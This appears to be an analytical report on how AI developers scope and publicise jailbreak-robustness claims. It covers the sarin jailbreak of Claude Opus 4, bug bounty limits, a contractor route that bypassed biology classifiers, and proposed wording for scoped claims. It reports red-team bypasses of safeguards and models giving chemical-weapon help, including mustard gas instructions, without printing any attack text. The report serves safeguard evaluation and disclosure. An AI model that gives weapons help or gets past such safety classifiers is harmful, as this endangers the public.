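Recent work on hacking safeguards fits the institute's view that robustness depends on the effort put into safeguards. OpenAI first treated a model as highly capable at hacking in February 2026 and has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each release since. With GPT-5.6, for example, it added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse. OpenAI built these classifiers specifically for hacking rather than relying on its biological safeguards.

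The UK institute tested the previous model, GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking, which worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

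Six hours is about as long as the institute's experts needed to get past biology safeguards on well-protected models in 2025, and far longer than the 10 minutes they needed outside biology on one of those models. The comparison is rough because the models and requests differed. We would expect this result if robustness in a second domain catches up once a company works on it directly.

The six-hour jailbreak also shows how much a test result depends on the attackers. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in hacking or any other domain. They may have tested the model after OpenAI's updates, but they also used only fixed attacks, whereas human experts can learn from each failure.

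The same thing happened with the next model. *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's safety document for that release, describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Even so, according to the security vendor Penligent, the document reports that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the ones it learned about. If hacking safeguards still had such gaps after this much work, it would be optimistic to assume that safeguards in less-tested domains have none.

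#### What GPT-6 Astra adds

With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI put more effort into the model's own refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of attacks that got through fell by about four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

Part of that gap may come from the choice of attacks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models. Those models were bound to score badly on it. If the cyber figures come from the same kind of prompts, they overstate how much better Astra would do against attacks designed for Astra.

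OpenAI ran the tests in its system card on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the finished product. These tests are useful for judging whether robustness carries over between domains, because the model's own refusals are the layer that all domains share. OpenAI reports high refusal rates on fixed prompts about biology, violence and hacking. One training effort seems able to improve refusals in several domains at once.

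OpenAI also tested whether the improvement extended to unfamiliar attackers. Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. In a harder test, other new attackers could respond to Astra's answers and try again, and a model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

These tests used attackers held out of training, but OpenAI doesn't describe holding out a hazard domain. If Astra's training included disguised requests about biology, violence and hacking, good results in those three areas don't show how well it resists attacks in a fourth. A direct test would measure how well a model resists attacks about chemical weapons before and after training it to resist attacks in biology and hacking only.

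GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest that the shared layer provided only part of that model's robustness. In OpenAI's tests, 41% of its cyber jailbreaks succeeded against the model, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for hacking in the version available to customers. The two groups used different attacks, and FAR.AI's may have been weaker. But if the classifiers explain the difference, much of Sol's robustness against hacking came from a layer that may offer little protection in other hazard domains.

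OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol and doesn't limit the claim to any domain. The jailbreak tests in the system card support the claim for biology, violence and hacking. They don't include a separate set for chemical weapons, although OpenAI puts biological and chemical threats in one category and says its safeguards cover a broad range of both.

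OpenAI's framework for testing those safeguards follows the stages an attacker would go through to make and use a weapon. OpenAI based it on three detailed scenarios, each with a different attacker and pathogen. A chemical attack would involve different materials and steps, so a safeguard could do well against all three scenarios and still have serious gaps in chemistry.

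## What happens to a red-team finding that falls outside the scope?

Red-teamers sometimes test hazards outside the scope of a developer's safeguards, and sometimes they don't know what that scope is. In May 2025, FAR.AI got Claude Opus 4 to give instructions for making the nerve agent sarin. Many readers concluded that Anthropic's new ASL-3 protections had failed within days of launch, although the classifiers central to those protections covered only biological weapons.

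### The footnote and the sarin instructions

Anthropic announced the protections on 22 May 2025 as "narrowly focused on preventing the model from assisting with CBRN-weapons related tasks". It used the CBRN label throughout the main text and said only in a footnote that the classifiers initially covered just biological weapons, which it believed accounted for the vast majority of the risk.

Soon afterwards Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, posted a thread about his team's test. He called the classifiers Anthropic's "key safeguard" and reported that his team had found a simple, repeatable way past them. He added that the filter on the model's answers had intervened so rarely that the team at first thought there wasn't one. The blogger thezvi quoted the thread in *Claude 4 You* and said the test lasted six hours.

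In hindsight, the small number of blocks FAR.AI met was a clue to the safeguards' scope, because a classifier trained to recognise biological weapons is unlikely to react to sarin. The few blocks may have been accidental, or they may have come from older filters. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that earlier Claude models already had similar classifiers, which Anthropic had since improved.

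Other people repeated the claim without the limit. thezvi quoted Anthropic's CBRN wording at length and concluded that the company had missed at least one simple universal jailbreak. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reported in its newsletter that a researcher had bypassed Opus 4's "WMD safeguards" and obtained more than 15 pages of instructions. Coffey then repeated this in an *AI Endgame* post about bioweapons and engineered pandemics.

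Someone from Anthropic soon replied online that the company's strongest protections did not cover the attack because it concerned chemistry. One reader checked archived copies of the announcement to see whether Anthropic had added the footnote after the news broke. The earliest copies already contained it.

Even after the correction, a critic in a 2026 online argument about Anthropic's safety policy cited the thread as evidence that jailbreaking would barely slow down anyone serious about building a biological weapon. FAR.AI then confirmed that it had missed the footnote when it put the thread together, and said it hadn't meant to mislead anyone. It added that it had later spent about 40 person-hours finding a real bypass of the biology safeguards, which worked in a range of settings. FAR.AI reported the bypass, and Anthropic patched it.

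FAR.AI had already announced in its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that it had found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of Opus 4 and GPT-5 and worked with both developers to reduce the risks. It described the risks as including CBRN, so readers still couldn't tell which findings concerned biology.

### What the sarin result was evidence of

A successful attack is evidence that a safeguard is weak only if a better safeguard would have been more likely to stop it. Even a perfect biology classifier would have let the sarin requests through, so their success was not evidence that the biology classifiers were weak. FAR.AI's later bypass did provide evidence of weakness.

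The six-hour and 40-hour figures don't show that biology was about seven times as well protected. The six hours may have been the length of a session with several people in it, whereas the 40 hours are a rough recollection of person-hours. FAR.AI's team had also practiced with the model before it attacked the biology safeguards.

The sarin result was still evidence about the product. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard required a model to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question", and that capability included help with chemical weapons. In its full report, Anthropic said it believed the measures achieved this for the model's "CBRN-related capabilities". FAR.AI's result counts against that belief, regardless of the footnote's limits. Anthropic had said it wasn't trying to withhold single, commonly available facts, but 15 pages of instructions look more like the long workflows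 it wanted to block.

Anthropic could point out that it had applied ASL-3 only as a precaution, and that if biology accounts for nearly all of the risk, a weakness in chemistry adds little to the total. It could add that a long answer may be wrong, and that success with one nerve agent doesn't show that the same method would work on most chemical weapons questions, which is what "universal" would require. These replies make the finding less alarming, but it still doesn't count as a success for the chemical safeguards, which at that point consisted mainly of the model's own refusals.

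The announcement's footnote was accurate and had probably been there from the start, yet a professional red team missed it, and so did a blogger who had read the document closely enough to quote it. Less specialised readers are unlikely to have done better. Adding the word "biological" to the main text would probably have prevented most of the confusion.

### Rejected or logged

A developer that receives a finding outside its scope can reject it, record it, fix it anyway or widen the scope to include it. The finder can also publish it. These outcomes often overlap, and outsiders can usually observe only some of them.

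Bug bounty rules exclude findings that fall outside the scope. Anthropic gave participants in its bounty free accounts, which they could use only for the bounty's eight biology questions. A participant who found a chemical jailbreak would have earned nothing, and would have broken the rules by looking for it with that account. Participants also had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which limited what they could tell others.

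OpenAI's general bug bounty, which opened in April 2023, paid for reports of security flaws in the company's software but excluded jailbreaks. OpenAI asked people to report those through a feedback form. In July 2025 it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT agent to answer all ten questions in a set on biological and chemical safety. Chemistry was in scope, but a jailbreak that worked only on the chemical questions would not have won the prize.

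A finding that earns no bounty can still be recorded. Anthropic lets users report dangerous answers from within its products or by writing to its safety team, and neither channel is limited to biology. But the public rarely learns what a company does with such reports, so it's hard to know how often an engineer reads a logged report.

The clearest example of a logged chemical finding comes from Anthropic's own testers. In early 2026 they ran pilot tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through a graphical interface. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* reports that the model provided those instructions and also kept accounts for a criminal gang. Anthropic wrote in the model's safety document that some of this misuse was absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. It concluded that its standard alignment training was probably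 less effective in graphical settings.

Anthropic returned to the subject in a separate report on sabotage. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* quoted Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had knowingly supported efforts to develop chemical weapons "in small ways". Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this voluntarily.

Anthropic published the finding in an odd place, though. The sabotage report is mainly about harm that a model might do on its own initiative. Axios reported that Anthropic considered that risk low but not negligible, and a hurried reader could easily think the rating covered chemical misuse by humans. The table on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report leaves out the graphical-interface tests because it measures what the models are able to do, while those tests measured what they would agree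 to do. But someone who checked the table for chemical weapons results would not find the only one that made the news.

The tests concern the model's training, so they don't show whether the classifiers covered chemistry at the time. A separate classifier might have caught the same answers in the finished product.

### Patched anyway

Developers sometimes fix problems that their strongest safeguards weren't meant to address. In 2025 FAR.AI tested whether leading models would try to persuade simulated users on harmful topics such as radicalisation and incitement. Many did, in their ordinary public versions and without a jailbreak. Persuasion isn't a CBRN hazard, so Anthropic's ASL-3 bounty would not have paid for the finding.

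FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about its results. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, it reported that the then-current Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 attempted harmful persuasion far less often, by more than 50 percentage points in some cases. FAR.AI credits its disclosure for fixes at Google and OpenAI. The timing is consistent with that, but new models differ from old ones in many ways, so some of the improvement might have come without the disclosure.

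This kind of problem was also relatively easy to act on because the models were complying with plain requests, and a developer could retrain them on similar requests, whereas closing the gap in chemical protection might have meant building another classifier.

Even an out-of-scope finding that a developer doesn't want to fix can be useful, because the same attack may work on hazards within the scope. A developer can try a method that succeeded in chemistry on the biology questions it cares about most. If the method works there too, the developer can train its classifier on variations of the attack, as Anthropic has done with in-scope jailbreaks. The test on biology questions takes little effort, so it is worth running before the developer rejects a report.

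### Published

Publishing a jailbreak puts pressure on a developer that a private report doesn't. Anthropic lists four factors it considers when deciding how to respond to a jailbreak: whether it is widely known, how much help it gets out of the model, what a fix would cost, and how the fix would affect honest users. A widely known chemical jailbreak is therefore more likely to get attention than the same jailbreak reported privately.

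Publication can also help attackers, so FAR.AI prepared two versions of its 2026 comparison of seven models. Timm and colleagues sent the full report to frontier developers before release so that the companies could correct errors and improve their defences. The public version omits the operational details, but governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request the full report.

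This arrangement doesn't depend on what a developer has promised to protect against. For example, Timm and colleagues included explosives in their tests. A company could reply that it never claimed strong protection against explosives, but its customers would still know how the model performed.

In May 2026 FAR.AI published *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download. Low-skill attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time in every domain tested, and a public jailbreak written for the previous version worked unchanged. FAR.AI pointed out that a developer can't fix released copies of such a model, so a shared jailbreak stays useful indefinitely. Publishing the finding can still warn people who are deciding whether to use the model, and may influence the next release.

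### Did the scope ever widen?

Anthropic later extended its classifiers beyond biology, but the public record doesn't give an exact date for chemistry. In February 2026, Anthropic described the classifiers as trained to target "relevant uses of concern", without listing them, and promised to keep examining chemical threats. By then it had hired contractors to search the web for public jailbreaks relevant to biological or chemical weapons, so its monitoring already covered more hazards than its bounty.

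The fallbacks for chemistry requests on Fable 5 show that some classifier covered at least part of chemistry by June 2026, about a year after FAR.AI's test.

There is little evidence that the sarin finding led to this change. Anthropic was already considering a wider scope when FAR.AI ran its test, and it attributed Fable 5's broad safeguards to more capable models and better-funded attackers, not to an old jailbreak. FAR.AI's result may have helped people inside the company argue for chemical protection, but it is hard to find a clear public case of an outside finding that widened a classifier's domain.

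In September, the bounty still covered only biology, months after chemistry blocks had appeared in the product. Developers can thus extend a safeguard to a new domain without extending the bounty that tests it.

### Payment follows scope

Suppose a skilled tester has a month to spare. She thinks she has a 10% chance of finding a universal biology jailbreak, for which Anthropic would pay $45,000, and a 60% chance of finding one in chemistry, for which it would pay nothing. Her expected earnings are $4,500 from biology and zero from chemistry, so if she needs the money, she will work on biology, even though she thinks she is six times as likely to find one in chemistry.

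This affects what a developer can infer from receiving no reports. Let *q* be the chance that a serious flaw exists and *d* the chance that someone finds and reports it if it does. If no report arrives, the chance that the flaw exists is *q*(1 − *d*) / (*q*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *q*), assuming that nobody reports flaws that aren't there. The figures below are invented and assume that *q* is 0.5 in each domain.

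| Domain | Chance that someone reports a flaw if it exists | Chance of a flaw after no reports |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, with payment | 80% | 17% |
| Chemistry, without payment | 5% | 49% |

A year without jailbreak reports is fairly reassuring in biology, but it provides almost no evidence of robustness in chemistry, where hardly anyone was looking. If the developer combines the two results in one statement, such as "we received no reports of universal jailbreaks", readers will give the lack of chemistry reports far too much weight.

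In 2025 Anthropic explained that bounty payments encourage people to report jailbreaks they might otherwise have kept quiet about, sold or shared. By the same logic, someone who finds a chemical jailbreak, which the bounty doesn't cover, has less reason to report it. The contractors who watch for chemical jailbreaks online may catch some of these, but only after the finder has passed them on.

Testers also have motives other than money. FAR.AI published its sarin result without any bounty for it, and plenty of people attack models for reputation or fun. The bounty can also reward some out-of-scope work indirectly, because a tester who discovers a general method in chemistry can try it on the eight biology questions and claim the reward if it works. It therefore rewards finding methods that carry over between domains, but not weaknesses that exist in only one, such as a missing classifier.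 The sarin result may well have exposed a weakness of this second kind.

There are good reasons to keep a bounty narrow. With a fixed set of questions, Anthropic can grade attempts automatically and compare participants. A chemical bounty would also pay a hundred or more people a month to extract information about chemical weapons, and some of it might leak.

The developer also needs the capacity to handle the reports it receives. In May 2025, Anthropic aimed to strengthen its classifiers against new jailbreaks within days or weeks, depending on their severity. By February 2026, it acknowledged that fixes for privately discovered jailbreaks had taken longer than it had hoped. If chemical reports joined the same queue, they could delay repairs to the biology safeguards. That is a real objection for a company that believes most of the risk comes from biology, though a small separate budget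 for chemistry would address much of it.

Anthropic also looks for gaps without a bounty, by consulting experts and running internal tests to assess whether its classifiers cover all the areas of concern. This probably measures coverage better than waiting for hackers does. Its weakness is that the company both chooses the areas of concern and judges whether it has covered them.

### Reporting that a vendor doesn't limit

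In ordinary software security, a company can run a bug bounty that pays for reports of the flaws it most wants to find, and a separate disclosure programme through which anyone can report anything else without payment. Governments have sometimes made disclosure programmes compulsory. In 2020 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered federal civilian agencies to set one up, and gave them two years to bring every system reachable from the internet into scope.

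*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes standard forms for reporting flaws in AI systems and rules of conduct for the people who look for them. It asks developers to run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and to give researchers a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against those who follow the rules in good faith. It also calls for shared infrastructure to pass reports on to everyone the flaw may affect, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's.

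If such a system had existed in May 2025, FAR.AI could have reported the sarin result as a flaw in Claude Opus 4 without first working out which classifier was supposed to stop it. The model had given help with chemical weapons, which Anthropic's usage policy forbade. Anthropic could then have replied that the biology classifiers weren't involved, and readers would have seen the finding and the reply together. Other developers could have checked whether the same method worked on their models.

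One objection to a broad programme is that it would attract a large number of poor reports. Many people can get a chatbot to write something offensive, and may believe they have found a serious flaw. Standard forms would help a company sort the reports, but someone would still have to read them, and reports about chemical weapons would need a reader with scarce expertise.

Another objection is that a detailed report of a working chemical jailbreak is itself dangerous, and sharing it with every affected company gives more people the chance to leak it. FAR.AI's two versions partly address this by restricting the details to recipients who need them. A real attacker could also abuse the safe harbour by claiming to be a researcher. Rules of conduct can limit this, for example by requiring testers to register beforehand and to stop once they have shown that a flaw exists. However, registration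 would also discourage some honest people who find a problem by chance.

The hardest cases arise when the developer and the finder agree on the facts. A company may have knowingly accepted weaker chemical protection, as Anthropic did in 2025. It would then see a chemical jailbreak as a predictable result of its priorities, while the finder would see a flaw. A reporting system can help the company track how often people find chemical jailbreaks and how much effort they need, and the company would need both figures to judge whether its priorities still make sense. The system can't settle the disagreement or oblige the company to build another classifier.

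## What other limits does a domain label leave unstated?

Biology is the domain that developers guard best, but "protected against biological misuse" can still be true for one attacker and false for another. It depends on how much help the attacker needs, what they already know, which product they use and when they try.

In its safeguards report, Anthropic interpreted its ASL-3 standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that a stricter reader might want every path covered. The company's claim therefore depends on which paths it considered likely.

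### How much help the attacker needs

Anthropic had in mind an attacker who is working on the kind of weapon its classifiers were built for and who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. It provisionally left threats involving only brief use of a model out of its main analysis, though it admitted that somebody might get a useful plan quickly and then carry it out without AI. The classifiers try to block short requests too, but Anthropic was less sure how much they reduced the risk from brief use.

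One of Anthropic's forecasts shows how much it matters whether misuse requires sustained help. The company expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Someone who needs help throughout a 60-day project would then have at most 6 to 12 usable days, with interruptions whenever Anthropic fixed a jailbreak. Someone who needs help for a single afternoon could wait for a usable day. If each day had an independent 10% chance of a working jailbreak, the chance of at least one usable day in a 30-day month would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

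The 96% figure is probably too high, because real jailbreaks would probably stay available for several days in a row. Anthropic also did better than its forecast, since it learned of no public universal jailbreak in the first nine months. But safeguards with the same failure rate could seriously obstruct a long project and only slightly delay a short one.

In Anthropic's trials, participants who had up to two days with Claude Opus 4 wrote much better plans for a biological attack, which is some reason to worry about short projects. But those plans still had critical failures, so two days of help wasn't enough to produce a sound plan, let alone a weapon.

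In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) accepted that sustained help is probably more dangerous than a single exchange, but disputed Anthropic's view that its models' poor strategic judgement limits what an attacker could get from one exchange. An attacker may be stuck on a single technical step that one answer could get them past. The disagreement is mostly about how much the attacker doesn't know. One answer probably won't help a novice much, because they lack so much other knowledge, but a trained scientist may be missing only one piece.

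Developers also make assumptions about how much effort an attacker can put in. When Anthropic set its top bounty at $26,000, it reasoned that 50 hours of skilled work would earn a tester $520 an hour. In 2026, it compared an automated red-teaming system with human bounty hunters on the same eight biology questions and three generations of classifiers. Anthropic reported that the system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied it in the other. The system needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

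This comparison shows that human hours are a poor measure of a safeguard's strength, because an attacker with similar software could do much of the work without a skilled person. It doesn't show that an outsider could build such software, or that the attacks found were good enough to help make a weapon.

### What the attacker already knows

Anthropic's first ASL-3 threshold concerned people with a basic scientific education. The five biology cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) all involved working scientists, who got around the company's ban on users in certain countries, often through resellers or disguised connections.

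In one case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have made a virus more harmful. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists. The platform's developer had set up a competitor's model to answer requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit documents from the same research that now emphasised how the changes weakened the virus.

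Another scientist spent weeks planning bird flu experiments, exchanging thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. These were among Anthropic's weakest models, and the company credits the classifiers on its stronger models with confining the work to these two. It judged that the scientist got limited help, mainly with data analysis and study design. The classifiers protected only some Claude models, so the scientist could still use unprotected ones.

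The classifiers largely allowed the work in the remaining three cases. A reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application about how a family of viruses evades the immune system. The draft took about an hour, so an expert can sometimes get valuable help without weeks of conversation. Anthropic explained that the classifier allowed this work because the research focused on weakening the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it.

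The other two researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. One told Claude to keep the identities of some proteins vague in official progress reports. According to Anthropic, the classifier let nearly all of this through by design, because it was meant to keep novices from making known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects.

These cases are good evidence that trained scientists want this kind of help and that classifiers designed with novices in mind allow a lot of it. They don't show that anyone made a weapon or meant to. Anthropic says it isn't claiming that the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries, which makes the cases hard for outsiders to check. The cases also weren't typical. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research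 efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Some news coverage went further than the evidence. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) more carefully described research that could have led to such weapons. But "blocked" could also mislead, because Anthropic stopped the researchers in the two toxin cases by banning their accounts for breaking its location rules. It would have needed different grounds to ban someone doing the same work in a permitted country.

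Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably tell what an expert intends, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities. The company runs a trusted access programme, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the toxin cases support it fairly well. Vetting can also fail, because people may not know they are helping to build a weapon. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. People like them could answer every question about their purpose honestly and still pass.

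### Which product the request goes through

A classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run on any of its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to models and judge their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with the classifiers, until April 2026. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

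The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have let anyone notice. Flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", so staff could find it only by going back to the raw transcripts.

Developers rely on several layers so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of dangerous requests and later monitoring misses half of those. If the layers fail independently, 2.5% go unnoticed. If one setting turns off both, every dangerous request that the model itself doesn't refuse goes unnoticed, and good test results for either layer wouldn't reveal this.

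In May 2025, Anthropic promised ongoing tests of whether its safeguards worked consistently across its products. It also wrote that any period in which its output classifiers were down and the model answered harmful requests would be somewhat like having a universal jailbreak available, but worse, though it expected such periods to be rare. The gap on the feedback platforms opened that same month. It was less dangerous than a public failure because only contractors could use it, but many of the vendors supplying them had weak screening. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have been hired, for instance as a red-teamer.

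#### What the review found

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

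This is reassuring about ordinary contractors if Sonnet 5 was good at spotting dangerous conversations. It is less reassuring about someone who took a red-teaming job to get dangerous answers, because that person's transcripts would be among the 378. If 35 of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty. Even if the sample included some, a reader might struggle to recognize them, since malicious and honest red-teamers ask for the same things.

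Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That argument depends on attackers needing sustained help. If one answer can be enough, the length of the conversations matters much less.

#### Why February's rating changed

Anthropic published its previous Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open. That report rated the risk as "very low" but, according to the August report, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic now rates the risk in February as "low".

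The August report raised the risk rating even though a review had found no clear misuse, because the rating concerns what could have happened. In February, Anthropic had overlooked a way for tens of thousands of people to use its models without the classifiers. The company also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that "other, similar issues unknown to us" exist. thezvi thought this was the right thing to worry about, and suspected that anyone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have found a way around them rather than a jailbreak. The report also raised a separate rating, for harm from misaligned models, from "very low" to "low", but The Next Web attributes that change to incidents in cybersecurity tests.

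Anthropic had already learned of a smaller gap on the same platforms. In April 2026, an outsider told the company that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological classifiers blocking its answers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

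Customers can also use Claude through other companies' services. The ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to document how its models would stay protected on those services, even if the partner's safeguards differed from its own. Anthropic wrote the document but kept it confidential. The platform for life scientists in the September report kept using Claude through partners that stored no data, so at least some of these routes are harder to monitor. A customer who reads that a model has biological safeguards can't tell from the public record whether they work equally well on every route.

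An average across products would hide this problem. If classifiers cover 99% of a company's traffic, they protect against 99% of the dangerous requests only if attackers are spread evenly across its products, but an attacker who learns of an unprotected route will use it.

### When somebody tested it

Developers can change a safeguard without changing the model's name. SecureBio now reruns its BioTIER benchmark regularly to track such changes. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports results from 6 October to early November.

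| Model | Score | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Harmless prompts answered | 37.3% (29 October) | 56.7% (5 November) |
| Grok 4.7 | Dangerous prompts refused | 88.5% (early October) | About 80% (early November) |

After one week, Opus 5.5 answered about 28 more of the 144 harmless prompts and still refused about 99% of the dangerous ones. This fits Anthropic's statement that it had kept reducing false positives since releasing Fable 5.1, whose safeguards resemble those on Opus 5.5. Grok got worse, answering roughly 34 more of the 398 dangerous prompts than a month before, while its score on harmless prompts, already very high, rose only slightly.

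SecureBio found that both changes came from blocks applied outside the model, so the companies had evidently adjusted the surrounding system. An earlier rerun of Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same kind of change in the other direction, with the share of dangerous prompts refused rising from 46% to 74%. Nearly all of the refusals were now outright blocks, whereas previously the model itself had declined. A test result from before the change would greatly understate the product's later protection. Most of the other models SecureBio tracked stayed steady, so old results can still hold, but a reader can't know which ones do without a new test.

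With Opus 5.5, honest users got more answers and the refusal score barely changed. But narrowing the safety margin may also have made disguised requests easier to get through, which BioTIER wouldn't detect because it doesn't include jailbreaks. Checking for this would require a new round of attacks on the revised safeguards.

Developers can change their safeguards much faster than they repeat their full assessments. In 2025, Anthropic could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, though deploying it sometimes took days. It promised to reassess at least once a year whether its safeguards were sufficient, and to review them before releasing a significantly different model. Opus 5.5's score rose by 19 percentage points in a week without a new model.

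## How should a public robustness claim state its scope?

A company can state the limits of a safeguard in a few sentences if it treats its claim as a sentence with blanks to fill. Seven blanks cover most of what a reader needs:

- the hazard domain, and the tasks within it that testers tried
- the model, its version, and the product through which people use it
- the attacks, and how much time, money or skill the attackers had
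- what counted as a success
- what the testers found
- what they left out
- the date

A robustness claim often needs to specify more than a domain. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests describing a threat in four parts: the harmful task, who might attempt it, how they would use the model, and how this would lead to harm. "Biological weapons" only partly describes the task, and it doesn't specify whether the attacker is a novice or a trained virologist.

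Leaving out part of a claim's scope can also make a number ambiguous. For example, "an attack success rate of 8.5%" for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could refer to either of two results. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests. The security firm Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in material such as files or web pages could hijack the model, and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, according to OpenAI's safety document. The user is the attacker in the first case but is more likely to be the victim in the second.

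### Three published claims

#### Anthropic, May 2025

When Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections, it stated several parts of their scope well. It wrote that the measures were meant to stop help with long, end-to-end weapons projects. Among the things it said they did not aim to do were stopping jailbreaks that aren't universal and addressing hazards other than CBRN weapons. But it put the most important limit, that the classifiers covered only biological weapons, in a footnote.

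A version that stays within the evidence could read:

> In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 classifiers that cover only biological weapons. They blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 test items, which Anthropic made by applying known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions. Testers found a few jailbreaks that may be effective, and Anthropic has fixes for them. Some vetted customers are exempt from the classifiers. For chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic relies on its older protections, mainly the model's own refusals.

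This version leaves out the public exercise on chemical weapons because that exercise tested different classifiers. It also drops the word "robust", which Anthropic applied to CBRN misuse as a whole in its full report. Readers who know the test and the result can decide whether the word fits.

#### OpenAI, September 2026

OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol". Readers can't tell from this comparison how robust Astra is. A model that refused 30% of attacks would be significantly more robust than one that refused 10%, but it would still be easy to misuse.

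OpenAI attributed the claim to offline tests and to internal and external jailbreak testing, but named no domain. Most of the missing details are in the system card. OpenAI also notes there that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released, so a claim that names "GPT-5.6 Sol" also needs a date.

A scoped version could read:

In tests that OpenAI published on 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra refused more jailbreak attempts than GPT-5.6 Sol on fixed prompts about biology, violence and hacking. Astra also did better against automated attackers that could adapt over several turns. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers that protect the finished product, and chose fixed prompts designed to defeat earlier models. In one set of hacking tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The fixed prompts did not include a separate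 set on chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

OpenAI may well be right about chemistry too, but without a chemical test its claim is a prediction, and the company could label it as one.

#### FAR.AI, July 2026

"No universal jailbreak found" is the most careful of the three claims, because it reports the result of a search and doesn't call the model safe. Timm and colleagues add that the result does not guarantee security. But readers who see the phrase without the report miss most of the other details.

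A fuller version could read:

In the week of 13 July 2026, FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through the companies' APIs. It found no combination that worked on at least 75% of 72 requests in any one of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. An automated evaluator judged the answers. FAR.AI did not try attacks that adapt to the model's answers, test the models as agents, or check whether the answers were accurate.

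All three rewrites are longer than the originals, but each would fit in the opening paragraph of an announcement. If a headline has room for only one detail about scope, the domain is usually the best choice, as the confusion over the 2025 announcement suggests.

### What a result of zero proves

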